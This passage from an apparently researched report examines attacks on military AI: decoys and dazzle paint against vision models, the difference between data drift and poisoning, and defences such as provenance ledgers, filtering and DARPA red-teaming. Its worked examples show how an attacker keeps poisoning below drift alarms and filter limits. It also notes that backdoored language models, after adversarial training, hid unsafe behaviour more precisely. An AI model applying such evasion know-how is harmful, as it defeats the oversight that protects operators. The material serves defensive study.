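The rule for combining sensors also determines how many of them an opponent has to fool. If the system reports a launcher only when all three sensors agree, hiding it from any one of them is enough. If the system accepts a detection from any one sensor, a decoy needs to fool only one. Developers can't make launchers harder both to hide and to fake just by changing how many sensors must agree.

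### Striped trucks and tyres on bombers

RAND also argues that opponents have cheaper and often more effective ways to hide than adversarial patterns. This gives opponents a reason to skip such patterns, but it doesn't make the model any safer. Russian forces have since tried at least two cheap methods that seem aimed at vision models.

In 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers with old tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane" (Newdick, 2026, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*). This is the most direct official statement that a field method affects such models. Moore gave no error rates and did not say that the tyres had saved any aircraft.

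Russian trucks with zebra stripes appeared in late May and early June 2026, while Ukrainian drones that use AI to help find targets were attacking supply routes up to 200 kilometres behind the front. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster, that the stripes push trucks "out of distribution", meaning the trucks no longer resemble the model's training images. A person can easily see through the disguise. Humphreys expected each design to work only briefly, because developers would retrain the model on thousands of striped trucks and the Russians would then change the pattern. Photographs soon showed a second, swirling design.

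Painting the stripes requires no knowledge of the drone's software, and the random roof patches in Woo and Lee's computer tests suggest that such a crude pattern could work. But Newdick points out that the stripes may not affect infrared cameras and that they make trucks much easier for people to see. Developers could also train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield has them.

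Opinions about whether the paint works come mostly from people with an interest in the answer. A Ukrainian drone commander, Major Mykola Kolesnyk, said it would not prevent strikes "in any way", according to United24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. A pro-war Russian channel also doubted that the stripes would affect current algorithms, as Charter 97 reported in *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026). The channel's doubt is a little more persuasive because it goes against its sympathies. Ukraine's defence-technology agency, Brave1, says a human authorises every strike. If so, a destroyed striped truck doesn't show that the model recognised it, because the operator may have found it without help.

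### Decoys in Ukraine

RAND left decoys for later work because of limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. This is a large omission because decoys avoid most of the difficulties the study found with patches. A decoy's maker needs no information about the model, and a full-size inflatable tank looks like a tank from any height at which a real one does.

Decoys can also fool the analysts who check the model's detections, whereas analysts can dismiss most ordinary false alarms by looking at them. In the earlier search of 100,000 images, the model found 90 launchers and raised 999 false alarms. Suppose the opponent adds 200 inflatable launchers and the model flags 180 of them. Precision falls only from about 8 to 7 per cent. But if the analyst rejects all the ordinary false alarms and accepts every inflatable, the list of confirmed launchers grows from 90 to 270, and two-thirds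 of them are fake.

The clearest evidence that decoys consume a defender's resources comes from the air war in Ukraine. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes the unarmed foam and wooden drones that Russia launches alongside armed ones. The decoys carry a lens that strongly reflects radar, which makes them look much like armed Shahed drones on a screen. According to media reports, they make up about half of each attack. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine has responded partly with interceptor drones that cost about $2,500, which reverses the cost advantage.

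The lens deceives the radar itself, so it would mislead a human operator as much as a classifier. Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk and now runs a company that makes decoys, argues that armies should design deception for the whole automated chain of sensors and models. But he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result". He also expects a new decoy to work best when it first appears, because developers can train a model to recognise it once they have confirmed examples.

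Field reports show that decoys are common but offer little evidence of their effect on models. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) describes cheap inflatable aircraft, tanks and air-defence systems, some supplied from China. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports false air-defence positions along roads in occupied territory. Miller (2026), in *Russia ‘uses dummy soldiers’ to fool Ukrainian drones*, suggests that AI systems could mistake such dummies for soldiers and waste ammunition, but cites no case of this happening.

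In early December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described dummy launchers that Russian troops leave in plain view near well-hidden real ones. A drone crew that finds the dummy may stop searching, and a system that ranks detections by confidence may put the dummy first because it is easy to see.

Published accounts also overrepresent decoys that crews recognised. Ukrainian crews release videos of these, but a decoy that fooled both the model and the crew may be recorded as a destroyed launcher.

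### China's "counter-AI" training

China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) treats an opponent's AI as a target. *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes a PLA doctrine that calls for troops to corrupt the opponent's data, exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, and destroy or overload its computers. Methods aimed at data include coatings and transmitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat and visual signature of another and imitate its engine vibration. PLA researchers also list poisoning, backdoors and adversarial attacks among their methods.

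Much of this is traditional deception. A vehicle with another vehicle's heat and radar signature would deceive a trained human observer too. Combining sensors, as RAND advises, may not expose such a decoy, because one that has the right appearance on camera, radar and thermal imagery can win a majority vote among the sensors.

In an exercise at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert, one side used AI-assisted targeting and appeared to destroy the other side's artillery. Many of its targets were decoy guns and false signatures, and it revealed its own positions by firing at them. When the umpires stopped the exercise, the deceived side had lost more than half its firing units. This account comes from the winning commander, and Singer and Graham, writing in Defense One, do not report how many decoys the software accepted or how many a human would have rejected. The exercise shows that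 a PLA unit practised against an AI-assisted opponent, but not how well such decoys would work against American models.

In August 2023, a Chinese air force drone regiment had its pilots sort real targets from fake ones, and *PLA Daily*, the army's newspaper, has urged commanders to practise overruling bad advice from their own AI. Singer and Graham also list Chinese companies that sell camouflage against several sensors at once, equipment that generates false radar targets, and inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts. The companies' catalogues show what buyers can order, but they are not tests against working detectors.

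China's official *People's Daily* claimed on 1 January 2026, in an article summarised by Chinascope, that AI-driven electronic warfare is moving from theory to active deployment and that decoys can make opponents waste firepower. TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* reports nearly the opposite claim from Chinese researchers about their own technology. They say flares failed to fool a model that recognises aircraft by their heat, with accuracy above 90 per cent in simulated tests. Neither claim comes with results from combat.

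The United States has little public evidence of its own. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says in its description of the SABER programme that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the risks to battlefield systems remain "largely unknown". SABER is building a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to test self-driving ground vehicles and then drones. SABER's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media that earlier work had focused too much on the model, even though an opponent could also manipulate the surroundings, sensors or data links (*DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*).

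The red team must consider effects on several sensors, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). The ground vehicles have cameras and laser scanners, and the drones have ordinary and thermal cameras. Testing effects on several sensors would be a more direct test of RAND's argument for combining them than the Uber accident is. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced in May that it will take part in the field tests under a two-year contract, so some results may not arrive before 2028.

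## Can natural drift be told apart from an attack?

When a classifier's data changes, the right response depends on the cause. If the world has changed, developers should retrain the model on the new data. If someone has poisoned the new data, developers should discard it, because retraining on it completes the attack. But if they discard legitimate data by mistake, the model goes out of date.

### The slow-versus-abrupt rule

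In their May 2025 guidance, NSA and its partner agencies call it crucial to distinguish drift from poisoning. They consider drift the more likely cause when a model's behaviour changes slowly, and an attack more likely when the change is "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions". They reason that drift ordinarily begins with small losses of accuracy, which grow if nobody corrects them, while attackers often want a large effect quickly.

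The agencies say "more likely", so the value of the rule depends on how common each kind of change is. They give no figures, but suppose for illustration that 2 per cent of the changes an agency notices are attacks, and that 80 per cent of attacks are abrupt, compared with 20 per cent of natural changes. An abrupt change would then raise the probability of an attack from 2 to 7.5 per cent. That may justify an investigation, but more than nine in ten abrupt changes would still be natural. If attackers read the guidance and slow down until only 20 per cent of attacks are abrupt, abruptness would no longer help distinguish attacks from natural drift.

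Natural changes are often abrupt. The agencies' list of causes of drift includes a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, which immediately multiplies every distance by 1.6, and a company merger that changes who opens which files. The Air Force target recogniser failed as soon as it received data from a different sensor, although nobody was attacking it.

Natural drift is hardest to tell apart from an attack at the outbreak of war. Vehicle movements, radio traffic and social-media posts can all change within hours, and an opponent also has the most reason to use its decoys and backdoors then. Drift and attack both become more likely at the same time, so analysts cannot use the timing of a change to determine which one caused it.

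Some hostile changes also call for retraining. The zebra stripes that suddenly appeared on Russian trucks were probably aimed at vision models, but the photographs of them were genuine. Developers who discarded those photographs as tampered data would have lost the examples they needed for retraining.

### A shift of 0.15 a month

Patient attackers are a bigger problem for the rule. The earlier classifier of network connections had a mean score of 2 for benign connections and 6 for hostile ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and a threshold midway between the means. Its developers now retrain it every month on that month's data. An attacker adds enough false examples to raise the benign mean by another 0.15 standard deviations each month. The developers have an alarm that fires if the mean moves by more than 0.5.

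| Month | Shift since last month | Shift since the start | Hostile connections missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 3.8% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 4.5% |
| 12 | 0.15 | 1.80 | 13.6% |

If the developers compare each month's data with the previous month's, the alarm never fires, and after a year the classifier misses about six times as many hostile connections as it did at the start. If they instead compare each month's data with a frozen baseline, a protected reference dataset that doesn't change, the alarm fires in month four, when misses have roughly doubled.

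Comparing each month with a recent average gives limited protection against a slow attack. The average of the previous three months trails the current month by only 0.30, which is too little to trigger the alarm. The average of the previous six trails by 0.525, which does trigger it, but an attacker who slowed to 0.14 a month would stay just below the limit. A moving baseline therefore limits how fast an attacker can shift the data. A frozen baseline limits the total shift, but the attacker can still stop at 0.45 and keep the miss rate at 3.8 per cent.

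The developers also need enough data. With 10,000 benign connections a month, chance typically moves the difference between two monthly means by about 0.014 standard deviations. With 100 connections a month, chance moves the difference by about 0.14, almost as much as the attacker does, so the alarm could easily fire a month early or late.

A frozen baseline also sets off alarms for harmless drift. If ordinary software updates raise benign scores by 0.05 a month, the alarm goes off in month 11 and every month after that, even with no attacker involved. Analysts who investigate a few such alarms and find nothing may stop looking carefully. The developers could reset the baseline to current data, but each reset lets a patient attacker shift scores by up to another 0.5 without setting off the alarm. The developers can limit this by keeping the original baseline for comparison even after they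 approve a new one.

The alarm also can't show how much of the shift came from each cause. If harmless drift adds 0.05 a month and an attacker adds 0.10, the alarm fires in month four just as before, and the total shift looks the same as if either one alone had caused it.

### Changes that a detector cannot see

Most drift detectors compare data from two stretches of time, called windows. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes this method misses. Suppose the data at time t is a mixture of two kinds, such as images of an area with and without launchers, and f(t) is the share of the first kind. Even with unlimited data, the detector cannot see the change if

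average of f over window 1 = average of f over window 2

for every pair of windows it compares. The data can vary greatly inside each window as long as the averages match.

A detector that compares each 30 days with the previous 30 misses any pattern that repeats every 30 days. A detector that uses a frozen baseline misses a repeating pattern only if it repeats with the length of the current window and has the same average as the baseline. For example, if launchers used to be in the open on a tenth of days, at irregular times, an opponent could bring them out on the same three days of every 30 without changing the average.

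Hinder and colleagues tested this on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs per setting and a current window of 100 samples. Their statistical test gives a p-value that should be close to zero when the data has changed. On a periodic stream designed to evade detection, a detector with a fixed reference window of 100 samples usually gave a lowest p-value between 0.28 and 0.63, which is no sign of drift. With a reference window of 150 samples, the p-value was 0.00 and the drift was obvious. Developers can therefore shrink the blind spots by running several detectors with different windows. Hinder and colleagues also warn that such attacks may be numerically unstable, so small errors could expose them.

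This method is better suited to hiding activity from a monitor than to slowly poisoning a model. Poison that leaves each month's overall mixture unchanged would do little to a model that developers retrain on whole months of data. The opponent also has to know the length of the window and control the timing.

Detectors that check each measurement separately miss changes in how measurements go together. An army that parked its launchers beside water towers, as in the earlier example, could move its lorries away from them. The images would still contain the same number of launchers, lorries and towers, so such a detector would raise no alarm. A monitor that checks only the inputs also misses flipped labels, because the inputs don't change.

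Developers can deliberately give a drift detector a blind spot so that it ignores harmless cycles. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. One-day windows raised alarms at weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak. Comparing each January with a baseline January could stop snow from setting off an alarm every winter. But an opponent who knew the schedule would then have a season in which unusual images attract less attention.

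### False drift injected into a stream

An attacker may set off a drift alarm deliberately, because many systems respond by training a new model on recent data. A false alarm can therefore lead a sound model to adapt to poisoned data. During a real change, an attacker can instead use false data to make the old conditions seem to persist, which delays an update the model needs. In both cases, annotators may spend their limited time labelling examples the attacker invented.

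*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) tested two kinds of attack on 12 data streams. Six were artificial, and the others were benchmark datasets from fields such as network security, physics and protein research. The streams held 1 million to 9.6 million examples. In one attack, the researchers gave wrong labels to a random 5 to 25 per cent of the examples. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false "concepts", each a group of 250 examples that formed a consistent pattern. They compared five standard drift detectors with their own by measuring the accuracy of a classifier that used each detector to decide when to update.

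All the classifiers still performed acceptably with 5 or 10 per cent of labels flipped. At higher rates, the ones that used standard detectors deteriorated, in many cases almost to the level of guessing. The false concepts did more damage, and at the highest levels every classifier with a standard detector performed worse than random guessing.

A hundred concepts of 250 examples each total 25,000 examples, which is 2.5 per cent of the smallest streams and about 0.3 per cent of the largest. This small amount of consistent false data did more harm than a much larger amount of random error. This matters for intelligence work because an opponent who stages a scene or writes a set of matching articles produces consistent data.

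Korycki and Krawczyk's own detector ranked first on all 12 streams under both attacks. It is a small neural network that learns a compressed description of the stream, measures how badly new data fits that description, and gives suspicious examples less influence when it updates itself. The rankings are easier to trust than the robustness scores behind them, because the published formula measures a loss but the researchers treat higher scores as better.

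Their results don't show that the detector can recognise malice. The researchers assume that real drift will become more and more common in a stream, while an attack will remain a small, perhaps periodic, part of it. A patient attacker who imitated real drift would violate that assumption, and the experiments did not include an attacker who adapted to the new detector.

Ordinary drift alarms are weak evidence of poisoning. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, poisoned a stream of network traffic from internet-connected devices and ran drift detectors alongside five classifiers that learn continuously. With a simple decision tree, their most sensitive detector raised 13 alarms on clean data, 13 when 40 per cent of the labels were false, and 10 when all of them were. With another classifier, it raised none on clean data and 15 and 10 on the poisoned streams. An analyst would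 have needed to know which classifier was in use to interpret the number of alarms.

The decision tree was also a poor test, because its scores on clean data match those of a model that gives every connection the most common label. Its alarms may have reflected only how the rarer label was spread through the stream.

Nwokoye and colleagues also counted how many alarms fell exactly on a poisoned example. They found one out of 24 in one test with altered inputs, and none in any test with false labels. These counts are hard to interpret as evidence that drift alarms miss poison. If 40 per cent of the examples are poisoned, about ten out of 24 alarms raised at random should fall on a poisoned one, and if all of them are poisoned, every alarm should. The low counts may reflect how the researchers matched alarms to examples more than how the detector performed. The alarms on clean data better support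 their conclusion that an alarm is not conclusive proof of poisoning.

### The retraining dilemma

Developers usually correct drift by retraining, and NSA and its partners advise them to update models regularly with current data. But every update also gives attackers a chance to introduce poisoned data. Nelson, Corbin and Blowers (2014) warned in *Evaluating data distribution and drift vulnerabilities of machine learning algorithms* that adversaries could influence systems that handle drift by retraining or by learning continuously. A model that is never retrained can't be poisoned through new data, but it becomes outdated.

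Attackers can still poison a detector under the compromise of retraining only on data that looks normal. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes a test of this policy on detectors that watch for false sensor readings, such as a wrong water level in a tank. The system retrained only on data that had raised no alert, so the attacker's poison also had to avoid raising one. The researchers still taught the detector, in small steps, to accept a reading it would originally have flagged, with little effect on its other decisions.

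Slow poisoning doesn't work against every system. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) argues that similar industrial detectors are robust to it. The researchers retrained their detector after each round of poisoning, adding the new poisoned data to the existing training data. Keeping old data in the training set dilutes the poison. In the monthly example, if half of each training set were the original clean data, a shift of 1.8 in the new data would move the training mean by only 0.9. The same dilution would slow the model's response to a real change.

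Refusing to retrain has a further drawback if older models are also more vulnerable to attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on Android apps from 2008 to 2020 and tested them on apps from later years, then repeated the tests after altering a few of the features that describe each app. Compared with a test on apps from the training year, accuracy under attack tended to fall further as the gap in years grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, where 1 would mean that a longer gap always brought a larger loss.

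The researchers described each app both by the permissions and other functions it declares and by the system calls it makes when it runs. These results are for apps run on real phones.

| Features | Training data | Accuracy on unaltered apps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared functions | One earlier year | 86% | 60% |
| Declared functions | All earlier years | 87% | 62% |
| System calls | One earlier year | 78% | 77% |
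| System calls | All earlier years | 69% | 67% |

With system calls, the attack hardly changed accuracy, so nearly all the loss over time came from ordinary ageing. The evidence that older models are easier to fool, and not merely less accurate, comes mainly from the declared functions, where accuracy sometimes fell faster under attack than on unaltered apps, particularly for models trained on data from the earliest years.

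Retraining on all earlier years helped slightly when models used declared functions but lowered accuracy by about ten points when they used system calls. The researchers suggest that old examples can dilute what a model learns about recent apps. Retraining therefore does not reliably correct drift, even when nobody has poisoned the data.

The study has two main limitations. The researchers altered lists of numbers that describe apps, not the apps themselves, so some altered versions might not run. They also call the link with age an association, because the apps, the malware and the phones all changed over those years.

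### Attacks on a classifier and its drift detector together

In August 2026, Yang, Lie and Papernot of the University of Toronto published *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. Part of their funding came through a grant programme linked to Canada's signals-intelligence agency, but their data was civilian Windows and Android malware.

The set-up resembles an intelligence workflow. A classifier labels each new file as harmless or malicious, and a drift detector ranks the files by how much they differ from the training data. Analysts inspect the 500 most unusual files and block any malware they find. In the Windows test, those 500 were about 8 per cent of the 6,212 new files. Malware gets through only if the classifier labels it harmless and the drift detector does not rank it among the 500.

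The attacker knew a random 10 per cent of the training data and used it to build substitute models. To evade the classifier, the attacker applied one fixed set of changes to every malicious file. To poison the training data, the attacker put the same changes into harmless files and submitted them through a platform that collects files from the public. Analysts correctly labelled these files as harmless, and the retrained classifier learned to treat the changes as a sign of safety. The results are averages over 30 runs.

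The classifier offered little protection on its own. The smallest changes disguised 78 to 79 per cent of the Windows malware, depending on the substitute model, and the largest disguised 96 to 100 per cent. Adding 100 poisoned files to a training set of more than 22,000 was enough to disguise 87 to 100 per cent.

CADE, one of the two drift detectors, measures how far a file lies from the centre of each known category. Very large changes made the malware look unlike anything in the training data, so CADE sent more of it to the analysts, and the attacker's overall success could fall. Adding more poisoned files could also reduce it. CADE's neural network has to tell files apart well enough to reconstruct them, and with more poisoned files it ran out of room near the centre of the harmless category and placed files with the attacker's changes further out.

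These results partly support the slow-versus-abrupt rule, because heavy manipulation was easier to detect, but they also give attackers a reason to keep their changes moderate. The results from CADE don't apply to every detector. The other detector, Transcendent, measures distance from the boundary between harmless and malicious files, so a large change that pushes malware deep into the harmless side can pass as normal. Yang and colleagues designed each set of changes using a substitute for either the classifier or the drift detector's network, and an attacker who used both might do better.

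The study also shows how hard it is to choose data for retraining. The defenders added the most unusual files to the next training set, because an ageing classifier is most likely to misclassify them. An attacker can exploit this policy by making poisoned files look unusual. The industrial system instead accepted only data that looked normal, and its attacker made the poisoned data look normal.

### Evidence that can separate the causes

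A drift alarm measures how much data has changed, and natural drift and an attack can produce the same measurement. Investigators therefore need other evidence to tell them apart.

Analysts can start by checking which sources changed. If war breaks out, radio traffic should rise at every receiver in range, while poisoned data often enters through one supplier. Suppose five suppliers each provide a fifth of the training data, and one of them causes the whole monthly shift of 0.15 in the overall mean. That supplier's own mean has moved by 0.75, so an alarm set at 0.5 for each supplier fires in the first month, even without a frozen baseline. This check takes little effort and can expose a patient attacker. It fails if the attacker can submit data through all five suppliers, and an honest supplier with a new camera would set off the same alarm.

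The amount of data from each source is another clue. With 100 genuine benign connections a month, an attacker needs about four false examples with a score of 6 to shift the mean by 0.15, but about 82 to shift it by 1.8. Those examples have to come from some source, and a supplier whose contributions grow twentyfold in a year should attract attention.

Provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed it, can show whether the data changed after collection. NSA and its partners recommend a cryptographically signed ledger to which users can only add entries, partly because it helps to identify the source of malicious changes. If distances jumped on the day an engineer switched a field to kilometres, an analyst could quickly find the cause in the ledger. But provenance can't show that a record was true to begin with, so a photograph with a complete history could still show a plywood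 decoy instead of a real fighter aircraft.

New labels can separate some of the remaining cases. Developers can give a random sample of the suspect data to annotators who have not seen the existing labels. If 4 per cent of the labels are false, a sample of 200 should contain about eight of them. Where the new and old labels differ, investigators should check whether the old one was correct when it was assigned. The label "civilian" was once correct for the vans that a militia later took over, which points to concept drift. A tank labelled "civilian truck" was wrong from the start, so either an annotator made a mistake or someone flipped the label. Mistakes are less likely than deliberate flips to affect only one kind of vehicle from one contractor. New labels can't expose clean-label poisoning, because its labels are correct.

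Investigators can also ask whether the change depends on the model. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) point out in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* that adversarial drift depends on the classifier in use, while most drift detectors assume that drift is independent of it. Natural changes such as snowfall occur regardless of which model is deployed. If accuracy drops on the deployed model but not on a secret second model, evasion becomes more likely. Similar results on both models are only weak evidence against evasion, because attacks often transfer between models, as they did in RAND's picture test.

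Independent collection is usually the best evidence, because the suspected attacker doesn't control it. An agency can send its own aircraft or satellite over the same area unannounced and compare the images with its suppliers' images. If only the suppliers' images have changed, the problem is in the data supply. If both have changed, something on the ground has changed. An irregular schedule also makes it harder for an opponent to time activity around the detector's windows.

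Independent images still can't show why the ground looks different. An opponent may have bought new launchers or put out convincing inflatable ones. To tell real launchers from decoys, the agency needs a source that the opponent didn't plan for, such as an intercepted order or an agent at the site.

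## Which data checks and training methods limit manipulation?

An attack is hard to tell from natural drift once the data has changed, so developers have good reason to make attacks difficult. They can check data before training and train the model so that bad data has less influence. They can also search a finished model for signs of tampering, which matters most when someone else built it.

### Hashes, signatures and ledgers

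NSA (2025) and its partner agencies issued guidance partly for defence contractors and the owners of US national security systems. The simplest check it recommends is a cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. Changing a single pixel in an image changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. A curator who publishes a list of web images can attach a hash to each one. Users recalculate the hash when they download an image and discard the image if the two hashes differ.

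Checking each downloaded picture against the hash the curator recorded stops split-view poisoning, in which someone buys an expired domain and swaps the pictures. But the check rejects any changed file, so users also lose genuine pictures that a website has compressed again. A picture that was already false when the curator hashed it will still pass.

A hash doesn't reveal tampering if the attacker can replace it along with the file. Digital signatures solve this problem because the supplier signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key's holder signed that exact version. NSA and its partners want suppliers to sign the original data and anyone who revises it to sign the revision. An outsider who breaks into the server then can't flip labels unnoticed, but a dishonest annotator with a valid key still can, although the signature shows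 whose key was used.

An append-only ledger makes it hard for insiders to alter past records. Each entry typically contains a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the links that follow it. The agencies' guidance is to add a new entry whenever an engineer permanently crops or resizes an image. Developers should verify the database's certificate before each training run, and if the check fails they should stop the run and audit the whole database. A ledger can also protect the frozen baseline used to detect slow poisoning. The agencies acknowledge that owners may need to delete old material, which is hard to reconcile with an append-only record. One compromise is to delete the image but keep its hash, so that the deletion stays visible.

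A valid signature shows that data hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not that the data was true then or is true now. The target-database entry for the school in Minab became false because nobody updated it after the site changed, so a signature on it would still have been valid on the day of the strike.

### Credentials, certificates and agreement between websites

Content credentials are signed metadata that can record where a photograph or video came from, how it was edited and what software produced it. They make it harder to pass off an edited picture as an original. But the guidance warns that users can't tell from the metadata alone whether the content is "true". If a soldier photographs an inflatable launcher with an untampered camera that attaches credentials, the credentials will be valid even though the launcher is fake.

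Analysts can infer little from missing credentials while much genuine footage lacks them. Valid credentials can also carry false information if the key holder is dishonest. For example, Russia's Defence Ministry misdated satellite images after the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. If the ministry had signed those images itself, it could have signed the wrong date.

NSA and its partners also advise buyers to consider requiring suppliers of datasets and models to formally certify that their products are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate and still deliver a model with a backdoor that nobody has found. Certification gives an honest supplier a reason to check for tampering and gives the buyer someone to hold responsible, but it offers little protection against a supplier working for the attacker.

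For web-crawled pages, which have no original version to hash and no curator to sign them, NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between websites. A developer might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them.

Requiring several sites to agree on a claim works only if the sites are independent. The Pravda network has 88 sites, so a rule that required ten sites to agree could accept its stories and reject a true report that only one local newspaper carried. Developers should instead count separate origins, for example by treating sites with the same owner or nearly identical text as one. Even then, the rule discards true reports about obscure places, where there may be only one honest source.

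### Grading the source and the claim separately

Intelligence services have an older way of handling this problem, the Admiralty code, which gives each report two grades. A letter from A to E rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 5 rates the credibility of the information, from "confirmed by other sources" to "improbable". An F or a 6 means that nobody can judge the source or the information, respectively. The grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a mistake and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth.

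Hashes, signatures and credentials affect only the letter grade, which rates the source's reliability. They help to confirm that a report came from the source it names, so that the source's record applies to it. The number, which rates the information's credibility, depends on outside evidence. If a satellite company with an excellent record delivers a signed image of a launcher in a field, the source may deserve an A, but the claim that the object is a real launcher deserves perhaps a 3, "possibly true", until something else confirms it. An anonymous photograph of the same launcher on Telegram starts at F6. If the agency's own radar and an intercepted order both confirm it, the grade becomes F1.

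A developer who kept only one trust score per image would probably give the satellite image more weight in training than the Telegram photograph, even though the photograph is better confirmed. Storing both grades would avoid this. Developers could train only on examples graded 1 or 2 and hold back the rest for checking.

### Filtering suspicious examples

NSA and its partners also recommend removing statistically unusual examples before training. At web scale, they call filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

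In the earlier classifier of network connections, ten false examples with a score of 12 raised the mean score of 100 benign examples by 0.91. Suppose the developers discard any example labeled benign that is more than three standard deviations from a protected baseline mean of 2, which excludes scores above 5. This removes all ten false examples and would also remove false examples with a score of 6.

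An attacker who knows the rule will place the false examples just inside the limit, at 5. Ten of them raise the mean by 10 × 3 / 110, or 0.27, so the filter cuts the damage by about 70 per cent. To do the original damage, the attacker now needs 44 examples instead of ten. The developers could tighten the limit to two standard deviations, but they would then throw away about one honest example in 20, and these unusual examples are often the earliest sign of a real change.

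This kind of filter limits the damage each example can do, so it works best with a cap on how many examples each supplier can contribute. It is less effective against poisoned data that looks normal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such attacks. In one, *Poison Frogs!*, no single training image looked suspicious. In another, on language models that learn from human preferences, false data making up 0.5 per cent of the total led to harmful behaviour, and simple anomaly filters failed to stop it.

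The NSA-led guidance also suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This advice is doubtful against backdoors, because more clean text in the training set made little difference to the ones that Souly and colleagues planted. The guidance limits the advice to cases with few poisoned examples, but that includes these backdoors, which used 250 poisoned documents among millions.

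### Training on altered inputs

Filtering protects the training data, while adversarial training is mainly a defence against evasion. During training, software looks for the small alteration of each image that most increases the model's error. The model then learns from the altered image with its correct label. In symbols, developers choose the model that minimises

average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of error(x + δ, y) ],

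where x is the image, y its correct label, δ the alteration and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel.

In the simple picture model described earlier, tiny changes to every pixel could move the total by about 0.9, because thousands of small weights added up. Adversarial training penalises a model for relying on many small weights like this. If it reduced the average weight from 0.01 to 0.003, the same attack could move the total by only about 0.28. The model would also respond less to faint but genuine clues, which is one reason adversarial training often somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The training also takes much more computing, because the software has to search for a new alteration of an image each time it trains on that image.

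Training on altered examples protects a model only against the kinds of alteration that developers include. A model trained to withstand changes of 3 per cent per pixel may still fail on a truck with zebra stripes, which change many pixels by far more. RAND's retraining on radar reflectors had the same limit.

Adversarial training can make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment on language models with planted backdoors, in which adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. This hid the unsafe behaviour better but did not remove it.

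### SABER's field exercises

Developers can train against realistic attacks only if someone finds out which attacks work outside the laboratory. DARPA's SABER programme is meant to find this out for classifiers and other models that interpret sensor data. DARPA has excluded language models from the programme's exercises.

Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identified eight points where a red team might attack a battlefield system, including the landscape in training images, the database that stores those images and the link that feeds live data to the model. SABER will measure the attacks by their effect on the whole machine. The main measure for ground vehicles is average speed, and for drones it is the share of failed missions.

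The programme combines damage, time and cost in one score for the red team:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, expressed on a common scale, and the θ weights sum to one. If an attack halves a vehicle's speed, P is 0.5. If T and C are also 0.5 and the weights are equal, R is 2.

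The target for the last experiment in each series is a score 40 per cent above the baseline. In this example, the red team could reach 2.8 by cutting T and C to about 0.29 each, without slowing the vehicle any further. A rising score would therefore show that attacks had become more efficient, but not necessarily more damaging. Bastian also describes 1/R as a proxy for operational security risk, although 1/R rises when attacks do less damage or cost more. P alone is a better measure of how exposed a system is.

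DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a program with a single 24-month phase. According to SIGNAL Media, the phase consists of four months of preparation, nine months of exercises with ground vehicles, nine months with drones and a short closing stage. Lockheed Martin won a contract worth up to $4.7 million in February 2026 (HigherGov, *HR001126CE029*), and BAE Systems won one worth $3.9 million (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*). Kitware received $4 million in May to develop physical attacks. If the schedule started with the February contracts, the drone exercises would begin around March 2027. The public record so far contains plans and contracts but no results.

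*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that US government red teams try to compromise the language models of one or two large AI companies, with the companies' consent. It leaves open how a red team could test an attack that poisons pretraining data. The difficulty is probably cost, since a full test would require training a large model on the poisoned data.

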